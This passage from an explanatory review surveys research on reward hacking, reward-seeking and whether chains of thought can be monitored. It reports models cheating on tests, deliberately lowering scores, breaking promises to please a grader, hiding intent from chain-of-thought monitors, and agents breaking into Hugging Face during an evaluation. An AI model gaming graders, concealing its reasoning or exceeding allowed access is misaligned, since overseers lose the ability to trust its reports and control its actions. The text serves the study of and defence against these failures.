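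The Claude case is the stranger of the two, because a model gains nothing by lowering its own score when the program grading it only measures accuracy. The model seems to have been reasoning about who might look at the result.

### Finding the flaws before training does

*Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (Biddulph and Carroll, 2026) proposes finding flaws in the grader, so that developers can repair them, by improving a model's instructions instead of its parameters. One model attempts the tasks. A stronger model reads the attempts and their scores, then rewrites the instructions to raise the reward. People can then read in the instructions whatever the stronger model discovered about the grader.

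They tried this on three tasks with deliberately flawed rewards. In one, a model had to link two words through common phrases and then list every reason its links might be wrong. Another language model graded the links after reading the whole response, so honest criticism could lower the score. One response defended "nowhere in" as a standard phrase.

The optimised instructions often described the hack in detail. When a language model deleted those parts, the measured reward fell, but the true reward rose and hacking became less common. Before it stopped improving, reinforcement learning needed roughly 20 to 160 times as many attempts as the search.

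Biddulph and Carroll made the search easier. In most of their experiments, they explicitly asked the stronger model to look for hacks and told the model that cleaned up the instructions which hack to remove. They also chose hacks that a model can carry out without reasoning. The method therefore looks useful for finding simple flaws in a grader, but it may miss an exploit that takes an agent fifty steps.

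### From cheating on tests to other misbehaviour

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that a model that learns to cheat on programming tests can also start to misbehave in other ways. They gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it by reinforcement learning in coding environments like those Anthropic uses for its own models. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in ways the training had never rewarded, including sabotage and cooperation with malicious users.

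The researchers then applied ordinary RLHF, training the model on conversations. The good behaviour it learned was largely limited to chat, and it still misbehaved on agentic tasks, in which it took actions with tools. A developer who tested the model only in conversation would have thought the problem was solved.

Telling the model in the training prompt that cheating was acceptable in this setting worked better. The model still learned to cheat, but it showed much less of the other misbehaviour. The usual explanation is that cheating against instructions fits the character of a dishonest assistant, so rewarding it strengthens that character generally, whereas rewarding permitted cheating doesn't. OpenAI found the reverse when it trained models on beneficial traits.

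The experiment shows what can happen once a model learns to cheat, but not how often models would learn to, because the researchers had told this one about the tricks. The new wording isn't a complete remedy either. Højmark and colleagues cite later work in which models trained with such prompts still generalised in undesirable ways.

### Reward-seeking

In *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, Meinke (2026) complains that people often confuse reward hacking, which is a behavior, with reward-seeking, which is a motivation. A reward-seeking model represents its grader in some way and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. Meinke gives an example of each combination of behavior and motivation.

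| | Reward hacking | No reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| **Reward-seeking** | A model hardcodes the results of the tests because it concludes that this would earn more reward | A model considers hardcoding the results but decides that a grader would probably catch it |
| **No reward-seeking** | In a boat-racing game, an agent goes round in circles to collect points, with no concept of a reward | A model solves the coding task without thinking about what would score well |

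A reward-seeking model is hardest to recognise when it decides not to cheat. It writes the program the user wanted and gets the same reward as a model that never considered the grader, so training doesn't favour either one. Adding more varied tasks doesn't solve this, because a competent reward-seeker also works out what the grader rewards on those tasks.

Højmark and colleagues expect the two models to behave differently when the grader is absent, makes mistakes or no longer has any bearing on the model's goals. Alignment tests are a poor way to find out in advance how a model will behave in these cases, because a reward-seeker may treat the test as another grader and do well on it.

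### Giving a model opposite beliefs about its grader

Researchers can tell a reward-seeker from a model that wants to please users by changing what each model believes about its grader. If both come to believe that the grader rewards double quotation marks in code while users prefer single ones, the reward-seeker should write double quotation marks and the other model should write single ones.

Telling the model this in a prompt works badly, because the model may not believe it or may recognise that it is being tested. When Højmark and colleagues wrote a prompt in which a grader's preferences conflicted with those of users, GPT-5.5 treated the conflict as a test and wrote the code that users would want.

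They therefore instilled the beliefs by further training on synthetic documents:

1. The researchers described an imaginary world in which the belief is true, for example one where OpenAI's code graders reward double quotation marks.
2. A language model turned each description into about 4,600 documents, such as news articles, internal memos and academic papers.
3. The researchers trained the model to predict the text of these documents, as in pretraining.

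The documents described only what people or graders preferred. If they had shown AI systems following those preferences, the model could simply have imitated those systems.

An early version of the method changed one belief at a time. It failed because a change in the model's behaviour did not show whom the model was trying to please. The researchers had trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents about a fictional EU law that favoured one way of writing code. The model changed its code because it inferred that the leadership would want to comply with the law. Likewise, a model that shifted towards the grader's preference might have done so because it thought users shared that preference.

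In the final version, the documents always set two authorities against each other. The researchers trained one copy of the model to believe that the grader prefers a feature and its rival prefers the opposite, and another copy to believe the reverse. Their measure is the difference between the two copies in log-odds:

gap = logit(rate when the grader prefers the feature) − logit(rate when its rival does)

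Here logit(p) is log(p/(1 − p)). A positive gap means the model follows the grader's preference. Log-odds are useful because the frequency of a feature that already appears in 95% of programs can rise by only 5 percentage points, however strongly the grader influences the model.

To check the method, the researchers trained one version of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to please the grader, another to please users and a third to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trained to please. But on three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users sided slightly with the grader on average. The researchers blame that version's training, partly because the original model already leaned towards the grader. The training did move it towards users, so how the gap changes from one version of a model to another is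 better evidence than the size of any single gap.

### What happened during o3's training

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints, or saved copies, from the reinforcement learning run that built the abilities of OpenAI's o3. None had received safety training, so they are not the o3 that OpenAI released.

The researchers used three harmless choices of coding style and four authorities: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and the fictional EU law. They trained 36 separate copies of each checkpoint to test every pair of authorities in both directions. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gaps in favour of the grader grew between the early and late checkpoints. The gaps between the other authorities changed comparatively little, though they should have grown too if later checkpoints were simply better at absorbing documents.

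The increase was uneven. For example, it was clear on short Python tasks, but results were mixed on a set of realistic agentic programming exercises.

A preference for quotation marks is harmless, so the researchers also tested honesty. A model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain file-editing tool, and then needed the tool to finish its task. Some copies of the model had learned from documents that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and others had learned the reverse.

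| Checkpoint | Broke the promise: grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise: grader rewards honesty | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

Learning that the grader rewarded finishing the task had little effect on the late checkpoint, which broke its promise 87% of the time afterward and at about the same rate before it saw any documents. When it saw documents in which the grader rewarded honesty, it kept its promise, even though those documents also described a leadership that cared more about finishing the task. A test run under that belief would have shown the model to be mostly honest.

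The pattern was the same in a second test, where a model could avoid trouble by falsifying a regulatory report. The early checkpoint's behaviour depended only slightly on its beliefs about the grader, while the late checkpoint's behaviour depended heavily on them.

In one example the researchers selected, a late checkpoint wrote in its reasoning that the leadership treated broken promises as failures. It then wrote that its responses were usually graded on whether the tests passed, before making the promise and breaking it.

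### Models trained to cheat

If reward-seeking and reward hacking are related, training models to cheat should also make their choices depend more on what they believe the grader prefers. Højmark and colleagues tested this on two models that others had trained to cheat, by having them choose between two ways of building lists in Python. They averaged the results over the grader's three rivals. For gpt-oss-120b, beliefs about the grader shifted the model's choices by 33 percentage points before it learned to cheat and by 86 points afterwards. For Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, the shift rose from 2 points to 15.

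These models seem to have learned something broader than a single trick for satisfying graders, such as skipping difficult tests, because the training to cheat had nothing to do with how programs build lists. But the effect was far smaller in Kimi, and two models are too few to explain why.

### A failure to replicate

OpenAI controls the o3 checkpoints, so outside researchers can't repeat that part of the experiment. The Allen Institute for AI, however, has published checkpoints of its Olmo 3 model from before and after RLVR. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, a project for an AI safety training course, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce the effect with these checkpoints and did not find it.

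One possible reason is that Olmo's training covered too few kinds of task. *Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model to suggest that more diverse reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely. A model trained with only a few kinds of grader can learn a separate habit for each, such as checking its arithmetic or running the tests. When there are very many kinds, a general habit of working out what the grader rewards helps with all of them. In the mathematical model, enough diversity lets reward-seeking become dominant even if it is very rare at the start. Olmo's training may not have been diverse enough for this to happen, but nobody has tested that explanation.

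Another possibility is that the documents had too little influence. Højmark and colleagues found in early experiments that models could state a new belief when asked but often failed to use it during a task. A less capable model might have more trouble with this, and its reward-seeking would then go undetected. The Olmo replication's use of adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters, is a less likely explanation, because the experiments that found an effect in gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 also used them.

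RLVR appears to have affected how Olmo reasons about being evaluated. *tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3* compares two 32-billion-parameter versions of the model that differ only in about three more weeks of RLVR. The longer-trained version's output mentioned a possible test roughly twice as often. SFT had also increased such remarks, and DPO had nearly eliminated them before RLVR brought them back. This doesn't contradict the failed replication, because a model can notice a test without changing its behaviour to suit the grader.

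The Olmo result is good evidence that RLVR doesn't always produce reward-seeking. It is much weaker evidence about training on the scale and variety of o3's, where Højmark and colleagues found an increase.

### Measuring what training selects for

Researchers would have less need to guess at such explanations if they could measure why a trait spreads during training. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. Its developers, who also include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, report that experiments on several models and training methods supported the framework.

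As a simplified example of a training pressure, suppose a model mentions its grader in 20% of its attempts at a task. Those attempts pass 60% of the time and the others pass 50%, for an average pass rate of 52%. Attempts that mention the grader score 8 points above that average, so reinforcement learning will tend to make them more common.

The figures don't show why attempts that mention the grader do better. Thinking about the grader might help the model pass, in which case developers would need to change the grader or the tasks. Or the model might mention the grader mostly in long attempts, which pass more often because they are long. Reducing the advantage of length might then be enough. Apollo Research wants to identify the pressures behind misaligned traits so that developers can act on the cause.

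### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They also took over a cluster of computers used for internal evaluations.

Meinke regards the incident as reward-seeking. He argues that training surely hadn't rewarded either action, so the agents must have arrived at both by pursuing a high score in a new situation.

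That is a good argument that the behavior wasn't a habit learned directly from training, but it leaves open what the agents were trying to achieve. Unlike the experiments on o3, the incident has no comparison group of agents with different beliefs about their grader. Agents determined to complete the task might have done the same without thinking about a grader at all.

### What is new since overoptimisation

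Biddulph and Carroll define reward hacking as any behaviour that raises the measured reward and lowers the true one. By that definition, the overoptimised summaries of 2020, which contained begging and swearing, are the same kind of failure as a program that looks up three expected results.

The two failures develop differently, however. With reward models, Gao and colleagues could predict the decline in quality from how far a policy had moved from its starting model. With a flawed checker, quality may be fine until the policy finds the flaw, then collapse on every task where the flaw can be exploited. There is no obvious reason why distance from the starting model should predict when this happens. One correction to the checker may end the exploit for good, whereas no correction to a reward model permanently stopped policies from earning reward through length.

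Models also now have more ways to interfere with their graders. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* classifies hacks by what they exploit, from surface features such as length and flattery to the tests, logs and tools people use to observe a model. A chatbot trained with RLHF could only write text for its judge, whereas a coding agent may be able to edit the tests. The simulated robot hand of 2017 did something similar when it blocked its judges' view, and the survey puts tricks with camera angles in the same class as rewriting tests.

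The late o3 checkpoint could reason about its grader and change its behaviour to suit, which the robot hand could not do. This ability affects the standard remedies as well as the failure. When a reward model overvalued strange answers, developers could collect new comparisons and train the model to stop giving them. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* asks whether the same approach works on a model that pleases its graders in order to achieve something else later. Training might change what such a model believes about its graders without changing its values. The paper considers it more likely that today's models want the grader's approval for its own sake, which would make them easier to correct. Even so, there is some early evidence that correction can be difficult. When Schoen and colleagues trained models not to scheme, the training carried over to new situations significantly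 less well when the model was more aware of its graders.

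## Since 2025: whether written reasoning can be trusted as evidence

People could judge an RLHF chatbot only by its answers, but a reasoning model also writes down how it reached them. OpenAI's coding models of 2025 often wrote that they were going to cheat before they did so. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), who came from several rival laboratories, called such written reasoning a new and fragile opportunity for AI safety. They recommended monitoring chains of thought for signs of intent to misbehave, but warned that monitoring would miss some misbehaviour and that developers' decisions could make it useless.

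There are two reasons to expect written reasoning to be informative. Hard problems need written working, so a plan for difficult misbehaviour should appear in it. And if training rewards only the result, as Pachocki explains, the model has no direct incentive to hide anything in its reasoning. He adds that this doesn't cover bad tendencies a model can act on without reasoning first. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a set of tests from OpenAI, supports the general idea. It reports that monitors that read the chain of thought do better than those that see only a model's actions, and that longer chains are usually more revealing.

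### The hint test

Faithfulness is the degree to which a chain of thought reports what actually determined the answer. Researchers usually test it like this:

1. A model answers a multiple-choice question.
2. The researchers ask again, with a hint in the prompt that points to a different answer.
3. If the model switches to the hinted answer, they check whether its chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

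Suppose a model adds up the primes below 20 and gets 77. Researchers then tell it that a Stanford professor guessed 78, and the model answers 78. A faithful chain of thought would include the model's trust in the professor, while an unfaithful one might instead justify 78 by counting 1 as a prime.

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran this test in 2025 with six kinds of hint. When a hint had changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time (as reported in Young's *Lie to Me*, 2026). More reinforcement learning on outcomes improved faithfulness modestly, then the gains levelled off. Unfaithful chains tended to be longer than faithful ones, so brevity doesn't explain why they left out the hints.

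Chen and colleagues also studied models that had learned through reinforcement learning to exploit hints for reward. The models mentioned doing this less than 2% of the time. This seems to contradict OpenAI's experience with coding models that wrote about their plans to cheat. The tasks may explain the difference, because rigging a set of tests takes some planning that copying a hinted answer doesn't.

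Young repeated the hint test on 12 open models from nine families, using 498 questions. Faithfulness ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and depended more on the model's family and training method than on its size. Models acknowledged hints that appealed to sycophancy, such as a user's suggested answer, only 53.9% of the time. Someone reading the chain of thought would therefore often miss sycophancy, one of the best-known faults of RLHF.

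Readers who see only a model's final answer miss far more of what influenced it than readers who also see its chain of thought. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had influenced one of 12 open models. In 55.4% of them, the model acknowledged the hint in its chain of thought but not in its answer. In 11.8%, it acknowledged the hint in neither.

These percentages depend heavily on what counts as an acknowledgement. A model can mention the professor's guess in its chain of thought and then write that it is ignoring the guess, which discloses the hint but not its influence. Young cites a comparison in which three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave faithfulness rates up to 12.9 points apart. The large differences between models are probably real, but the gap between the 2025 and 2026 studies may partly be due to different counting methods.

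### Whether the answer depends on the reasoning

A chain of thought can also mislead without any hint, if the model settled on its answer before writing the reasoning. In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) argue that everything in the prompt that affects the answer should pass through the chain of thought. They divide this into three requirements, shown here with invented failures on the prime-number question.

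| Property | Requirement | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | The chain is enough to determine the answer | The chain says only to add the primes carefully |
| Completeness | The prompt contains nothing more that bears on the answer | The professor's guess decides the answer, but the chain leaves it out |
| Necessity | Changing the chain changes the answer | The model would have answered 77 whatever it wrote |

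The hint test checks completeness. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) measured necessity in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* by cutting a chain of thought short after each token and making the model answer immediately. If the model was as likely to give its final answer after ten tokens as after the full chain, the remaining tokens made no difference. They averaged the difference in likelihood between the shortened and full chains over all the cut-off points. They also tested sufficiency by removing the answer from the chain and asking another model to work it out, with and without the original question.

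They then trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with RLVR on 40 kinds of puzzle. The causal importance of the reasoning fell on 19 of them, and its sufficiency fell on 17. By the end of training, the reasoning had almost no effect on the answer in 18 tasks. On tasks where both measures ended low, a model trained to answer directly improved about as much, so the chain of thought was apparently unnecessary.

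Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. This fits the idea that a model relies on written reasoning when it can't solve the task any other way. The models were small and hadn't been trained to reason beforehand, so the figures are weak evidence about a frontier model working on a hard proof. Later models may also find the same tasks easier and depend less on written reasoning to solve them.

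Yu and colleagues found that a little SFT on good worked reasoning before RLVR raised both measures. Adding the measures to the reward also raised them and did not reduce accuracy.

*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) is more favourable to RLVR. It reports that RLVR can make reasoning easier to monitor even when monitorability is not rewarded, probably because the reasoning settles into narrower, more predictable patterns. The benefit was negligible when the training tasks were too hard, and training with longer contexts could reduce it even as performance improved, so RLVR has no single effect on how informative the reasoning is.

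### Whether to grade the reasoning

Developers who try to solve the problem by rewarding reasoning that looks honest face the same difficulty as in RLHF, where training on people's approval made wrong answers more convincing. Process rewards have a milder version of this difficulty. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reported that penalising a model's "bad thoughts" left most of the misbehaviour in place and led the model to hide its intent.

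Leaving the reasoning ungraded avoids that pressure but doesn't guarantee that the reasoning is honest. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* shows that a model trained to write safe-looking answers may start to write safe-looking reasoning too, even when the grader never sees the reasoning. The same parameters produce both, so training one can change the other. Safe-looking reasoning also makes a safe-looking answer more likely, so rewarding the answer reinforces both.

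The KL penalty may also make written reasoning misleading. Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK AI Security Institute, compared two training runs in which models learned to cheat on coding tasks. The model trained with a KL penalty cheated while its reasoning suggested otherwise, and the model trained without one reasoned openly about cheating. The penalty may have discouraged reasoning about cheating because the starting model rarely wrote about it. The researchers call the work preliminary, and a difference between two runs could have other causes.

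Developers differ on whether to grade a model's reasoning during training. OpenAI's policy is not to grade chains of thought, and the judge in deliberative alignment didn't see them. Pachocki writes that OpenAI also hid o1-preview's reasoning from users, mainly to avoid later pressure to supervise it and secondarily to stop competitors from training on it. DeepSeek's safety reward model, by contrast, read R1's reasoning as well as its answers.

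Mistakes in complicated training code can also undermine a policy against grading. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* criticises Anthropic for mistakenly exposing chains of thought to training pressure more than once. It notes that protecting the reasoning hadn't been a top priority because Anthropic's safety case didn't rely much on reading it. It also praises OpenAI for apparently having avoided the mistake.

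OpenAI also accidentally graded written reasoning in some training runs for released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking and several smaller or faster models. Its *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* explains that a new automated check found the affected runs. OpenAI found no clear sign that the models' reasoning had become harder to monitor, but couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* says this evidence removed 80% of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused the reviewer.

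### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and announced that the model's chain of thought was substantially less useful for monitoring than those of earlier models. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which Astra performs a task and another model, the monitor, answers a question about what Astra did. The score combines how often the monitor detects a behaviour that occurred with how often it correctly reports that a behaviour did not occur.

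| What the monitor could read | Astra's score compared with GPT-5.6 Sol's |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought | Lower at most lengths of reasoning, with a smaller gap at longer lengths |
| Actions and final answers | Higher |
| Everything | Lower at most lengths |

Most of the decline came from Astra writing less. Its chains of thought were shorter, more often empty or nearly empty, and often lacked the evidence the monitor needed. In three sets of tests, the gap mostly disappeared once Astra reasoned for longer.

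In two others it didn't. One involved destructive actions, and the other health questions to which the researchers had added a patient's opinion. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the chain of thought gave what looked like an independent justification. Longer reasoning doesn't help if it omits what influenced the answer. However, Astra's final answers cited the patient's opinion more often than Sol's did, which partly explains why Astra scored higher when the monitor read only actions and answers.

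On coding tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, Astra often described its workaround as ordinary code organisation, while Sol more plainly described its own as bypassing a constraint. OpenAI doesn't consider this proof of deliberate concealment.

Astra is also much better at following instructions about its own reasoning, such as to write only in lowercase or to avoid certain keywords. When the reasoning ran to between 750 and 1,250 tokens, Astra followed them 60.9% of the time, while Sol managed 16.1% and the older GPT-5.5 only 1.7%. In 2025, *ReasonIF* found that reasoning models mostly ignored such instructions, and counted this as a fault. But it was reassuring for monitoring, because a model that can't control its reasoning probably can't disguise it either. As recently as March 2026, OpenAI described models' reasoning as generally easy to monitor.

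The company hasn't fully explained the change, but it is fairly confident that the cause wasn't any significant direct grading of the reasoning. Astra's control over its reasoning grew during reinforcement learning, and models with more of this control also tend to be better at solving problems without written reasoning. That ability is itself a problem, because when a model doesn't need to write out a plan, the monitor has nothing to read.

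Some press reports blamed Astra's design. Fortune (2026) described a reported technique called recurrent depth, which saves computing power but does part of the reasoning in a form other than natural language. According to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026), OpenAI disputes that the technique made Astra's reasoning less transparent. In the system card, the company says it is quite confident that architectural changes don't explain Astra's greater control over its reasoning.

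Pachocki expects the trend to continue for three reasons. Models now mix reasoning with messages to people, other AI systems and tools, and developers have to supervise many of those messages. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and better pretraining lets them do more without it. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) gives some experimental support. Models that predicted text better after pretraining could do more without a chain of thought, as could models with certain changes in architecture. Reinforcement learning and training on model-written data could increase models' control over their reasoning. The researchers call working without a chain of thought and controlling it imperfect stand-ins for monitorability, but conclude that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their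 reasoning.

OpenAI released Astra anyway because its tests suggested that the model was better aligned. In simulations of 54,218 coding tasks, a monitor flagged 34 of Astra's responses for serious misbehaviour and 73 of Sol's. But OpenAI's monitor reads the chain of thought along with the actions, so a model that writes less about its intentions could receive fewer flags without behaving better. This probably can't explain the whole difference, because many of the flagged actions, such as deleting data without permission, are visible without the reasoning. It is a bigger concern for deliberate underperformance, which can look like an honest mistake.

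### Training for informative reasoning

One response is to train the chain of thought to be informative, without telling the model what a good thought looks like. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward a chain for making the model's output easier to predict. For each prompt, the model writes several chains of thought, each followed by an output. The reward for a chain is:

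[log P(output given its own chain) − log (average P(output given each of the chains))] / length of the output

Suppose the model writes four chains, and one of them leads to a program that hardcodes the test results. Given that chain, the model would write the program with probability 0.8. Given the other three, the probabilities are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. The average is 0.3, so the reward before dividing by length is log(0.8/0.3), or 0.98. If all four chains made the program equally likely, the reward would be zero, because reading the chain would not help predict what the model would do.

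Training gives no extra reward to chains already in the top quarter, so it concentrates on the less informative ones. A separate constraint limits how much the outputs that follow a given chain can change. Without it, the model could raise its reward by inventing a private code in which a harmless phrase meant it would cheat. Training uses no monitor, so the model doesn't learn to satisfy a particular one.

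Anwar and colleagues first tried to repair two models whose reasoning had become misleading. One was a small coding model trained to pass visible tests while evading a monitor. The other was a customer-support model that had learned to conceal product defects by training on documents that described this behaviour and how it was monitored.

| | Coding model, before → after | Customer-support model, before → after |
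|---|---|---|
| Misbehaviour | Cheated on 86.3% → 26.6% of tasks | Denied a defect in 55.6% → 24.5% of cases |
| Misbehaviour that the monitor caught | 1.4% → 37.4% | 39.5% → 93.1% |

The coding model's share of honest solutions also rose, from 11.2% to 48.6%. Training had made it more likely to write chains of thought that already led to correct code. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the monitor's improvement, because rewarding the coding model for length alone raised the detection rate only to 3.9%. Without the constraint, the monitor detected more cheating but wrongly flagged 20.1% of outputs without cheating, compared with 3.9% with the constraint.

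The repairs were incomplete. The monitor still missed more than 60% of the coding model's remaining cheating, and the customer-support model had denied defects in only 0.7% of cases before it learned to conceal them. In a third experiment, the researchers trained a 120-billion-parameter model to shorten its reasoning, then tried to restore the monitorability it had lost. They recovered 56% of the loss on one set of questions, 42% on another and 24% on a third, while keeping most of the reduction in length. Their summary that the method recovers "most or all" of the loss is therefore overstated.

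The method also helped a model that nobody had deliberately spoiled. On three safety benchmarks, a monitor reading unfinished chains of thought became 5 to 11 points more accurate at predicting whether the answer would be safe. The reasoning's measured effect on the answers didn't increase in those tests, but the model less often wrote a plan in its reasoning and then gave an answer that didn't follow it.

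A chain of thought can make a model's answer predictable without revealing why the model gave it. If the professor's guess leads a model to answer 78, a chain of thought that argues for 78 on other grounds makes the answer perfectly predictable and can earn the full reward, but the hint test would still count it as unfaithful. Jia and colleagues address that gap more directly by changing how the model learns from a reward. One of their methods stops training from strengthening the direct route from the prompt to the answer, so it strengthens only the route through the chain of thought. In models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, their methods made shortcuts and cheating more visible in the reasoning.

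Neither group has shown that its method works on a model as capable as Astra. Anwar and colleagues say it is still unknown whether their gains survive further training or active attempts at evasion, particularly as models do more without written reasoning. Scoring alternative chains also requires much more computation for agents that work over many steps. The researchers cite Google DeepMind's finding that Gemini 4 Argon generally writes out its reasoning but can leave information out when told to. They propose testing whether their training strengthens the habit of reasoning openly in models that can already do otherwise.
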